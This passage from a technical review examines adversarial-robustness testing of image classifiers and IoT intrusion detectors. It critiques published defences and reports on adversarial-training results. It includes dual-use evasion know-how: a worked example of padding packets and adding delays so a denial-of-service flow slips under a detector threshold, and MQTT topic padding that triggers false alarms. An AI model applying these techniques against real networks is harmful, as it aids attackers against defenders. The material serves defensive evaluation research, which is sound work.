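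| Defence | AutoAttack | Adapted attack | Best known accuracy of the unmodified network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

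Each of these defences appeared to improve its network under AutoAttack, but the improvement disappeared under attacks adapted to the defence. For MeanSparse, the adapted attack was APGD with BPDA, which restores a gradient where the defence had set it to zero. For the neural ODE, adversarial examples computed on the unmodified network were enough to remove the apparent improvement. The 1.6-point gain that Amini and colleagues reported for MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 therefore looks like an artefact of the test.

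Adapting the attack to the defence doesn't always lower robust accuracy much. MixedNUTS, which mixes a robust and a standard classifier, has 95.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy fell only from 70.08% to 69.71% under an attack designed for it.

Randomised defences need a different version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for every APGD step, left out FAB, and had Square keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. The robust accuracy of one randomised defence from 2019, used together with adversarial training, fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

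A tester can usually work out how to adapt an attack by finding the part of the system that gradients cannot pass through. That part may be a rounding step, a filter that cleans the input, or a threshold that rejects suspicious inputs. If the defence adds a component to an existing network, it takes little extra effort to attack the network without that component and then try the same adversarial inputs on the full system. The attack should target the system's final decision, because an input that fools the classifier but triggers the rejection threshold has not succeeded.

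### Other budgets and norms

Accuracy can drop sharply just above the training ε, so a test should cover several values of ε, from zero to well above the one used in training. The results also serve as the fifth warning check.

*Auto-ART* tests at five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, five ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 2.0, and four ℓ1 budgets from 1 to 10. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, so an attacker with an ℓ1 budget does best by concentrating the change on a few of them. *Auto-ART* runs only C&W and DeepFool for ℓ2 and only one attack for ℓ1, so its results for those norms are looser upper limits on robust accuracy than AutoAttack would give.

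To measure how well a model resists an attacker who can choose between norms, a tester has to check, image by image, whether it classifies each one correctly under every attack. Separate results for each norm aren't enough. Suppose a model classifies 85% of clean images correctly, 60% under an ℓ∞ attack and 50% under an ℓ2 attack. The share it classifies correctly under both attacks could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

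Architecture affects how well a model resists attacks under norms not used in training. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet models against ℓ∞ attacks and tested them on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Models resisted the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks better if their first stage was a short stack of convolutions instead of a single layer that cuts the image into patches.

The test should also include ordinary disturbances such as fog, because adversarial training can make a model less accurate under some of them. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They also report that adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of corruption in that dataset. Since an average can hide losses like those in fog, an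 outdoor camera needs to be tested on the conditions it will meet.

### How much clean accuracy adversarial training loses

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust model with older robust ones. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, instead compares 186 RobustBench models with standard models. The table gives the average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points. "Matched" compares each model with a standard model that has the same or a similar architecture, and "exact matches" includes only pairs with the same architecture.

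| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap, matched | Gap, exact matches (number) | Gap to the best standard model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) | 29.47 |
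| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) | 17.88 |

The matched gap is the better measure of how much adversarial training itself reduces clean accuracy, because the best standard models also have better architectures and often more data. But 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model has more than 64% clean accuracy, but their average in the tables is 87.5%. The tables are the ones to use because they agree with RobustBench's own numbers.

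The CIFAR-100 gap of 17.47 points seems to contain a further error. *VanillaBench* puts a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the substitute architecture, WideResNet-40-8. On CIFAR-100, a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. The largest gap in the CIFAR-100 results, 34.48 points, implies the same 95.34% baseline if it belongs to the WideResNet-70-16 with 60.86% clean accuracy on RobustBench. The 13.96-point gap from exact matches is therefore a better estimate, though it covers only ten models.

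Other problems make the gap look too small. About a quarter of the ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 used additional training data, while their baselines generally did not. For many ImageNet architectures, the baseline comes from an older training recipe, and newer recipes give standard models higher accuracy.

The averages also mix old and new models, published between 2018 and 2024. Robust CIFAR-10 models from 2020 had a mean clean accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 91.4% for those from 2024. The ten most robust models average 93.65%, about two points below a typical standard WideResNet, but they are mostly large networks trained on millions of synthetic images. Someone with a small network can expect a loss of clean accuracy closer to the average, or can use one of the methods for narrowing the gap.

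Copies of RobustBench's CIFAR tables from April 2026 contain no models published after 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' model is still first on CIFAR-10, though its robust accuracy is well below the plateau they predicted. On CIFAR-100, a model from 2023 is first, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded that RobustBench's code had last changed in March. The rankings are a good source of tested models up to 2024, but a newer method's absence from them is not evidence of its quality either way.

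### When the gain outweighs the loss

The share of attacked inputs and the cost of each error, which determined the best β earlier, also determine whether adversarial training is worthwhile at all. Waseda and colleagues presented these figures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ICLR 2025:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.17% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 82.45% | 50.04% |

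Adversarial training loses C = 11.72 points on clean inputs and gains R = 50.04 points on attacked ones. Let a be the share of inputs that are attacked, and suppose an error on an attacked input costs k times as much as an error on a clean one. Adversarial training has the lower total cost if a × k × R is greater than (1 − a) × C, which gives a break-even share of

a = C / (C + kR)

With all errors equally costly (k = 1), this is 11.72/61.76, or about 19%. With k = 10, it is 11.72/512.12, or about 2.3%.

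Suppose 50 out of 1,000 inputs are attacked. The standard network makes about 55 errors on the clean inputs and 50 on the attacked ones, or 105 in total. The adversarially trained network makes 167 and 25, or 192 in total, so it is worse if all errors count equally. If an error on an attacked input counts ten times as much as one on a clean input, the weighted totals are 555 for the standard network and 417 for the adversarially trained one, which is then the better choice.

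An operator may find it easier to estimate the share of attacks than the cost of an error. Solving for k gives the cost ratio at which the two networks break even:

| Share of inputs attacked | Break-even cost ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 234 |
| 1% | 23 |
| 5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 19% | 1 |

The calculation makes several assumptions, and some matter more than others:

- The attacks in use are as strong as the one in the test and stay within the same budget. The slides do not name the attack behind the 50.04%. If a stronger one lowered it to 45%, the 19% threshold would rise only to about 21%. Weaker attackers could change the result more. If they left the standard network with 40% accuracy and the robust one with 65%, the threshold would be 32%.
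- Each attacked input is a single attempt. An attacker who can try five different inputs, each with an independent 50% chance, succeeds at least once 97% of the time. If one success is enough to do the harm, the benefit of adversarial training nearly disappears.
- The share of attacks doesn't depend on the defence. Attackers may give up on a robust model or move to an easier target, and they may also attack more often once they find a weak one.
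- All clean errors cost the same, and the classes are as common in use as in the test set.
- Training, memory and energy are free. An operator can add their cost to the clean side of the comparison.

A better robust model changes the threshold considerably. The AR-AT network from the section on clean accuracy, with 87.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% under AutoAttack, would break even at about 11.5% if all errors counted equally.

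### What a test report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat the test and the break-even calculation from the report. That takes at least the following:

- The threat model: the norm, the budget, which features an attacker can change, and what the attacker knows.
- The attack: its name and version, the number of steps and restarts, the number of test images, and any adaptation to the defence. Results at several budgets belong here, along with the outcome of the five warning checks.
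- The standard baseline: clean and robust accuracy for a network with the same architecture, training data and amount of tuning. If the robust model used synthetic images, the baseline should use them too.
- The compute: hardware, training time, peak memory and, if possible, energy. The total should include parameter sweeps and failed runs, and the accuracies should come with their spread over several random seeds.
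- The device version: the exact file that the device runs, with its numerical precision and any pruning. Clean accuracy, robust accuracy, memory and time per decision should all come from that version.

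## Adversarial training for IoT intrusion detection

Small changes to a record of network traffic often produce one that no real connection could generate, whereas any set of pixel values within the valid range is still an image. A detector trained on such impossible records learns to resist attacks that cannot happen, and testing a detector on them gives little evidence of how it would handle real attacks.

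### How a detector classifies traffic

Most of the detectors in this section classify flows, which are the sequences of packets that two devices exchange over one connection. Software on a gateway or server groups the packets into flows and computes features for each one, such as the number of packets, the total bytes, the duration and the time between packets. The classifier uses these features to label the flow as harmless or part of an attack, and some classifiers also identify the type of attack.

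Many detectors use decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree classifies a record through a series of tests, such as whether the traffic exceeds 90 packets per second. A random forest classifies by a vote among many trees. XGBoost and LightGBM add trees one at a time, each reducing the errors of the earlier ones. Isolation Forest needs no labels, because it splits the data at random and flags the records that are separated from the rest in the fewest splits.

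A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM cannot attack it directly. Black-box attacks can still work, including attacks computed on a substitute neural network.

### One flow record, changed in two ways

Suppose an infected camera takes part in a denial-of-service flood, and one of its flows has 40 packets of 60 bytes each. The table shows this flow with two possible changes. The first is an FGSM step that moves every feature by 1% of its range, so a packet count that ranges from 0 to 250 moves by 2.5 packets. In the second, the attacker adds 10 bytes of padding to each packet and 2 milliseconds to each gap between packets.

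| Feature | Original | FGSM step | Padding and delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packets | 40 | 37.5 | 40 |
| Total bytes | 2,400 | 2,900 | 2,800 |
| Mean packet size, bytes | 60 | 45 | 70 |
| Duration, seconds | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.468 |
| Shortest gap, milliseconds | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Longest gap, milliseconds | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| Destination port | 80 | 735.35 | 80 |
| Uses TCP (1 = yes) | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |

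The FGSM record is impossible because it contains half a packet, its shortest gap is longer than its longest, and 37.5 packets of 45 bytes do not add up to 2,900 bytes. Its port number is not a whole number, and the attacker could not choose the port freely because the flood has to reach the one where the target's service listens. Other features, such as the size of the target's replies, are also largely outside the attacker's control.

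The record with padding and delay is possible, and it could fool a detector. The original flow sends about 103 packets per second and the altered one about 85, so a decision tree that flags flows above 90 classifies the altered flow as harmless. Adding the altered flow to the training data, labelled as an attack, would push the threshold below 85. Harmless flows of 85 to 90 packets per second might then cause false alarms, which is one way adversarial training can lower clean accuracy.

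A flow can be valid traffic but useless to the attacker. If the camera waited an extra second between packets, the flow would take 39 seconds and send about one packet per second, and a detector could reasonably classify it as harmless. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) therefore requires an adversarial example to be both valid traffic and a working attack of its class.

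For a neural detector, PGD can meet the first requirement by changing what the attacker controls instead of the features directly. If p is the padding per packet in bytes and d is the added delay per gap in milliseconds, the total is 2,400 + 40p bytes, the duration is 0.39 + 0.039d seconds, and the two gap features are 5 + d and 20 + d milliseconds. The chain rule combines the gradients for these features into one gradient for p and one for d. After each step, the attack rounds p to a whole number and keeps p and d between zero and the largest values at which the flood still works.

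### Constrained perturbation with A2PM

The Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method (A2PM) takes its constraints from recorded traffic. For each class of attack, it finds the range of individual features and the combinations of values that occur together, then perturbs records within those limits. For example, if port 80 appears only with TCP in the recorded floods, a suitable pattern will not pair it with another protocol.

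A2PM does not need gradients, so it works on decision trees. It leaves harmless flows unchanged because its purpose is to disguise attacks. The user still has to decide which features belong together, because a record can be impossible even when each value is within its own range. For example, if the shortest gap between packets ranges from 5 to 30 milliseconds in the recorded flows and the longest from 10 to 50, a method that treated the two separately could set the shortest to 25 and the longest to 15.

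Vitorino and colleagues tested A2PM on two public datasets. IoT-23 contains traffic from real IoT devices under malware attack, and Bot-IoT contains botnet traffic from a testbed with some simulated devices. For adversarial training, they added one perturbed copy of every malicious flow to the training set. For the attack, A2PM perturbed each malicious flow up to 30 times, stopping if the model misclassified it and using only the model's predicted class as feedback.

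With standard training, XGBoost detected over 99% of malicious IoT-23 flows before the attack and 68.4% afterwards, while LightGBM fell to 26.0% on Bot-IoT. With adversarial training, random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM all stayed above 97% on Bot-IoT.

Many of the errors confused one type of attack with another, which is less serious than missing an attack. On Bot-IoT, the accuracy of random forest and XGBoost with standard training fell to about 65% when any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. When only the label "harmless" counted, their accuracy was 87.5% and 97.1% respectively. Adversarial training restored random forest to 99.98%, its accuracy before the adversarial attack.

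Vitorino and colleagues excluded harmless flows from these accuracies so that correct answers on unaltered traffic would not hide missed attacks. But a model that called every flow an attack would score 100%. Isolation Forest kept 99.98% on IoT-23 throughout the attack, but that figure alone doesn't show whether it had learned to recognise attacks or just raised more alarms. Bot-IoT has too few harmless flows to distinguish these reliably, with only 477 among its 668,522 flows. About 143 of those are in the test set, so a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by 0.7 percentage points.

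The training copies were also not worst-case examples, because A2PM made them before training without checking whether they fooled the model. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiment, training on random noise gave almost no protection against FGSM. In the IoT experiment, one simple variation per flow was enough, perhaps because the test attack made similar variations and tried at most 30 of them. An attacker who searched for the trees' thresholds might do better.

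### Neural networks and the loss of clean accuracy

Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested a neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units on NSL-KDD, a 2009 collection of general network traffic rather than IoT traffic. It classified 99.61% of the unaltered test records correctly. When the attacker had white-box access and a large enough perturbation budget, FGSM lowered this to 14.13% and PGD to 8.85%.

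They then trained on mixtures of clean and PGD examples, with 30% to 90% of the records perturbed. A larger training budget improved robustness up to a point, but a larger share of perturbed records had no consistent effect. Clean accuracy fell slightly in their plots. They suggest that the decision boundary moved, as it does in image classifiers. A slight fall from 99.61% can matter, since losing one percentage point would more than triple the number of errors.

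The attacks used the same method as for images, which also changes the numbers that encode a connection's protocol and service. The 8.85% therefore measures how sensitive the network is to changes in its inputs, not the share of real attacks it would detect.

### A test with FGSM alone

Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, report almost no loss. They trained XGBoost on about 9.1 million flows from NF-ToN-IoT-v2 and tested it on 3.9 million. The flows covered nine types of attack and one harmless class. For adversarial training, they added FGSM versions of the training flows, keeping the original labels.

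| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.4% | 39.4% |
| Adversarial | 95.3% | 94.5% |

The paper gives no value for ε, so the size of the changes is unknown. It also does not explain how FGSM got a gradient from a tree-based model. If the gradient came from a substitute model, the result measures resistance to transferred examples, and a direct attack on the trees might succeed more often. The test would be even easier to pass if it reused examples computed for the original model.

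FGSM was also the only attack used in both training and testing, so the 94.5% shows only that the model learned to handle records altered this way. A better test would compute new adversarial examples for the retrained model, include an attack that needs only predicted labels, and use only changes that a real sender could make.

### When a defence stacks too many parts

In *Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach*, Le, Cho and colleagues (2026) combined adversarial training with an ensemble, an anomaly detector and a median filter. They tested the combination on two tree models and two neural networks (TabNet and a residual network). The table gives their results on RT_IOT2022, a dataset of IoT traffic. Accuracy under attack means accuracy under PGD for the tree models and average accuracy across six attacks for the neural networks.

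| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 99.5% → 77.6% | 28.0% → 76.5% |
| LightGBM | 99.5% → 77.6% | 21.3% → 76.5% |
| TabNet | 97.9% → 76.7% | 91.1% → 76.5% |
| Residual network | Down 0.7 points | 94.4% → 97.0% |

Three of the four models lost 21 or 22 points of clean accuracy. The same three ended up with almost identical accuracies, with or without an attack, which would also happen if they gave nearly every flow the most common label. Le and colleagues report that performance on the smaller classes collapsed. A small gap between clean and robust accuracy is not evidence of a good defence, because a model that gives every input the same label has no gap.

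The median filter is the least suitable part. It replaces each feature with the median of itself and the features on either side. This can remove noise from an image, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, but neighbouring features in a flow record may be unrelated. The duration might sit between the packet count and the port only because someone chose that column order. Le and colleagues found that larger filter windows substantially reduced accuracy on both clean and attacked data.

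Adversarial training alone did better than the full combination on the tree models. On Web_IDS23, a dataset of attacks on web applications, it gave XGBoost about 92% accuracy averaged over the adversarial attacks, while the full defence reached only about 54% under PGD. The 22-point loss therefore comes from the combined defence and is not a normal effect of adversarial training.

### Why a small rise in false alarms matters

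Attacks are common in the test sets but rare on most networks. In the NF-ToN-IoT-v2 test set, only 27% of the flows are harmless. Gurung and colleagues' original model flagged about 2% of these harmless flows as attacks, but 99% of its alarms were still correct because most of the flows were attacks.

Suppose a factory network carries a million flows a day, 1,000 of them malicious, and the detector catches 99% of the malicious ones. The table shows the results at four false-alarm rates (the share of harmless flows that the detector flags).

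| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Correct alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 999 | 990 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 2,997 | 990 | 25% | 99.7% |
| 2% | 19,980 | 990 | 4.7% | 98.0% |
| 4% | 39,960 | 990 | 2.4% | 96.0% |

False alarms triple between the first two rows, although clean accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, a drop most papers would call negligible. A team that can check 2,880 alarms a day (120 an hour) can handle all the alarms in the first row but not in the second. At 2%, a day's alarms would take the team more than a week to check.

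The same arithmetic applies to the fall in accuracy from 95.4% to 95.3% that Gurung and colleagues report. On this network, that 0.1-point loss would add about 1,000 false alarms a day if all the new errors were false alarms, and none if they were all confusions between types of attack. Overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error increased, so studies of intrusion detection need to report the false-alarm rate separately.

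An operator can compare a standard and an adversarially trained detector fairly by adjusting both thresholds until each detector raises the same number of false alarms on recorded harmless traffic. The better detector is the one that then catches more attacks, both altered and unaltered. Measuring a false alarm rate of 0.1% takes many harmless flows. At that rate, 10,000 flows would produce only 10 false alarms on average, and chance could easily make it 5 or 15.

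### An attack that causes false alarms

An attacker can also make harmless messages look malicious, so that analysts waste time on false alarms. Ahsan and Liu (2026) describe such an attack in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*. The attacker must control one device, but does not need to know the detector's parameters or training data.

The attack uses MQTT, a lightweight protocol that sensors use to publish readings under named topics. The attacker adds spaces to the topic name and the reading. The message stays harmless, but several features change together. For example, with a 20-character topic and a 10-character reading, the MQTT length field is 2 + 20 + 10 = 32 and the TCP packet carries 34 bytes of data. Adding five spaces after the reading raises these to 37 and 39, and also changes the checksum and the next sequence number.

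Ahsan and Liu sent 83,016 padded messages to a real MQTT server in their laboratory and tested four neural detectors on them. The detectors had been trained on Edge-IIoTset, an industrial IoT dataset in which none of the attack classes contains MQTT traffic. All four had classified the dataset's original MQTT messages perfectly, but one flagged 80.19% of the padded messages as attacks and the other three flagged all of them. One of the four detectors uses no MQTT features, but the padding also affects the TCP features it relies on.

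The padding may not be the only cause. The messages came from a different network from the training data, and Hakim and colleagues found that moving a detector to a new network can ruin its performance even without an attacker. Testing unpadded messages from the same laboratory would show how much of the effect comes from the padding. One influential feature was the TCP checksum, which changes with every message and does not indicate intent, so dropping it would be a sensible first step.

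Ahsan and Liu also simulated the effect on a team that checks 120 alarms an hour. Total waiting time for genuine alarms rose from 9.49 to 11.41 hours per day, an increase of only about three seconds for each of more than 2,000 genuine alarms. However, the simulation kept the total number of alarms constant by replacing genuine alarms with false ones, whereas in practice false alarms would add to the total. In their scenario, each device sends one message per second, so a single device with 80% of its messages flagged would cause about 2,900 alarms an hour, far more than the team could check unless software grouped them.

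### What retraining against false alarms did

Ahsan and Liu defended the detectors by retraining them with 5, 10 or 25 padded messages for every 100 original MQTT messages. Nearly all of the damage was in how the detectors labelled real attacks. These results are for the detector that had resisted best, retrained with 10 padded messages per 100. Recall is the share of a class that the detector labels correctly.

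| Class | Recall before | Recall after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 100% | 100% |
| Password attack | 14% | 89% |
| SQL injection | 92% | 19% |
| Port scanning | 51% | 0% |

Overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94% because harmless packets make up about 71% of the test set. The retrained detector labelled the port scans as a type of denial-of-service flood, so it would still have raised an alarm. Before retraining, it had also confused password attacks with SQL injection, but in the opposite direction. An analyst would get the wrong description of an attack more often than no warning.

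Another detector changed in nearly the same way, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. Retraining both detectors on only the original data would show whether the padded messages caused it.

The fourth detector did much worse. Its accuracy fell from about 97% to about 52%, even with the smallest number of padded messages. A model that labelled every packet harmless would be more accurate, so the retraining must have failed outright. Ahsan and Liu suggest that 18 features were too few for the detector to fit both the padded messages and the attacks.

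The remaining detector kept its 97% accuracy on the original test set, but it classified only 34.7% of messages correctly when Ahsan and Liu made up topic names from random combinations of real words. Two other retrained detectors classified all of these messages correctly. Good clean accuracy and success against the training attack were therefore not enough to predict how a detector would handle a slightly different attack.

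### Measured training times

In *Defending the Defender*, Sheikh, Singh and colleagues (2023) measured training times on TON_IoT, a dataset of 461,043 records. They created 400,000 more records with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates records and another tries to tell them from real ones. They then trained three detectors on the combined data, including an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences.

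| Model | Processor | Original records | With generated records | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | CPU | 32 s | 8 min 51 s | 16.6 |
| Four-layer neural network | CPU | 18 min 22 s | 32 min 23 s | 1.8 |
| LSTM | GPU | 45 min 10 s | 58 min 16 s | 1.3 |

The combined dataset is 1.9 times as large as the original, which accounts for the neural network's longer training time. The random forest took much longer than that, possibly because the generated records were hard to separate and the trees had to grow larger. These times reflect training on more data and do not include a PGD loop, because the GAN produced all the records in advance. Training with an attack that runs on every batch could take a quite different amount of time.

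The accuracies are hard to reconcile. The LSTM reached 98% when tested on original and generated records together, but 67% on original records after training on the same mixture. Original records make up about 54% of the mixture, so even a perfect score on the generated ones could not raise overall accuracy above 83%. The random forest's 96% and 65% are inconsistent in the same way. The two tests must have differed in some other way, such as in the labels.

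Sheikh and colleagues describe the machines only as CPU-based and GPU-based systems. The LSTM failed to train on the CPU machine. Vitorino and colleagues used a computer with an 8-core processor, 16 GB of memory and a 6 GB graphics card. Creating the training copies with A2PM added only a few seconds. Adding one copy of each malicious flow increased the training set by about 54% for IoT-23 and nearly doubled it for Bot-IoT.

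Le and colleagues used a workstation with an Intel Core i7-10700K processor and 64 GB of memory. They name the computation needed for training as a main obstacle to using their defence, and they ran their main comparisons on a 5% sample of the data to reduce it. None of these machines resembles a sensor or a small gateway, so the times cannot show whether a device could retrain its own model. They are more useful to an operator who trains on a server, where even the slowest run in the table took less than an hour.

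### How realistic the attacks are

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds that researchers usually test defences under simplified threat models. It argues that a realistic threat model depends on the task. Altered data for an anomaly detector should stay consistent over time, and altered sensor readings should stay within physically plausible ranges. An attack on a controller needs testing in a feedback loop, because each change affects the readings that follow.

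The table applies similar questions to the studies in this section.

| Study | What the attacker uses | Check that altered traffic is possible | Attacks in training and testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vitorino and colleagues | Predicted class | Recorded ranges and combinations | A2PM in both |
| Debicha and colleagues | The whole model | None described | PGD in both |
| Gurung and colleagues | A gradient of unknown origin | None described | FGSM in both |
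| Sheikh and colleagues | A GAN trained on the dataset | None described | The same GAN in both |
| Le and colleagues | The whole model, or a substitute for trees | Limits on features in one of the attacks | Several, including one adapted to the defence |
| Ahsan and Liu | Knowledge of MQTT | A real server accepted the messages | Padding in both, plus new topic names |

The attack that causes false alarms is the most realistic in the table, because Ahsan and Liu sent the messages over a network and extracted the features from the captured packets. Among the evasion attacks, A2PM has the most thorough constraints, but Vitorino and colleagues altered records rather than live traffic. They did not check whether a flood with the altered timing would still overload its target.

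The review lists NSL-KDD among realistic industrial benchmarks, although the dataset contains no industrial processes or IoT devices. The review's broader finding still fits these six studies, since most trained and tested with the same kind of attack, and only one sent altered traffic over a network.

A more convincing test of evasion would start with recorded packets from a real attack. The tester would add delays or padding and replay the packets against a spare device to confirm that the attack still works. The detector's own software would then compute the features from these packets, so they would be consistent with one another. The recording should also include several days of harmless traffic from the network where the detector will run, so that the tester can count false alarms as well as missed attacks.
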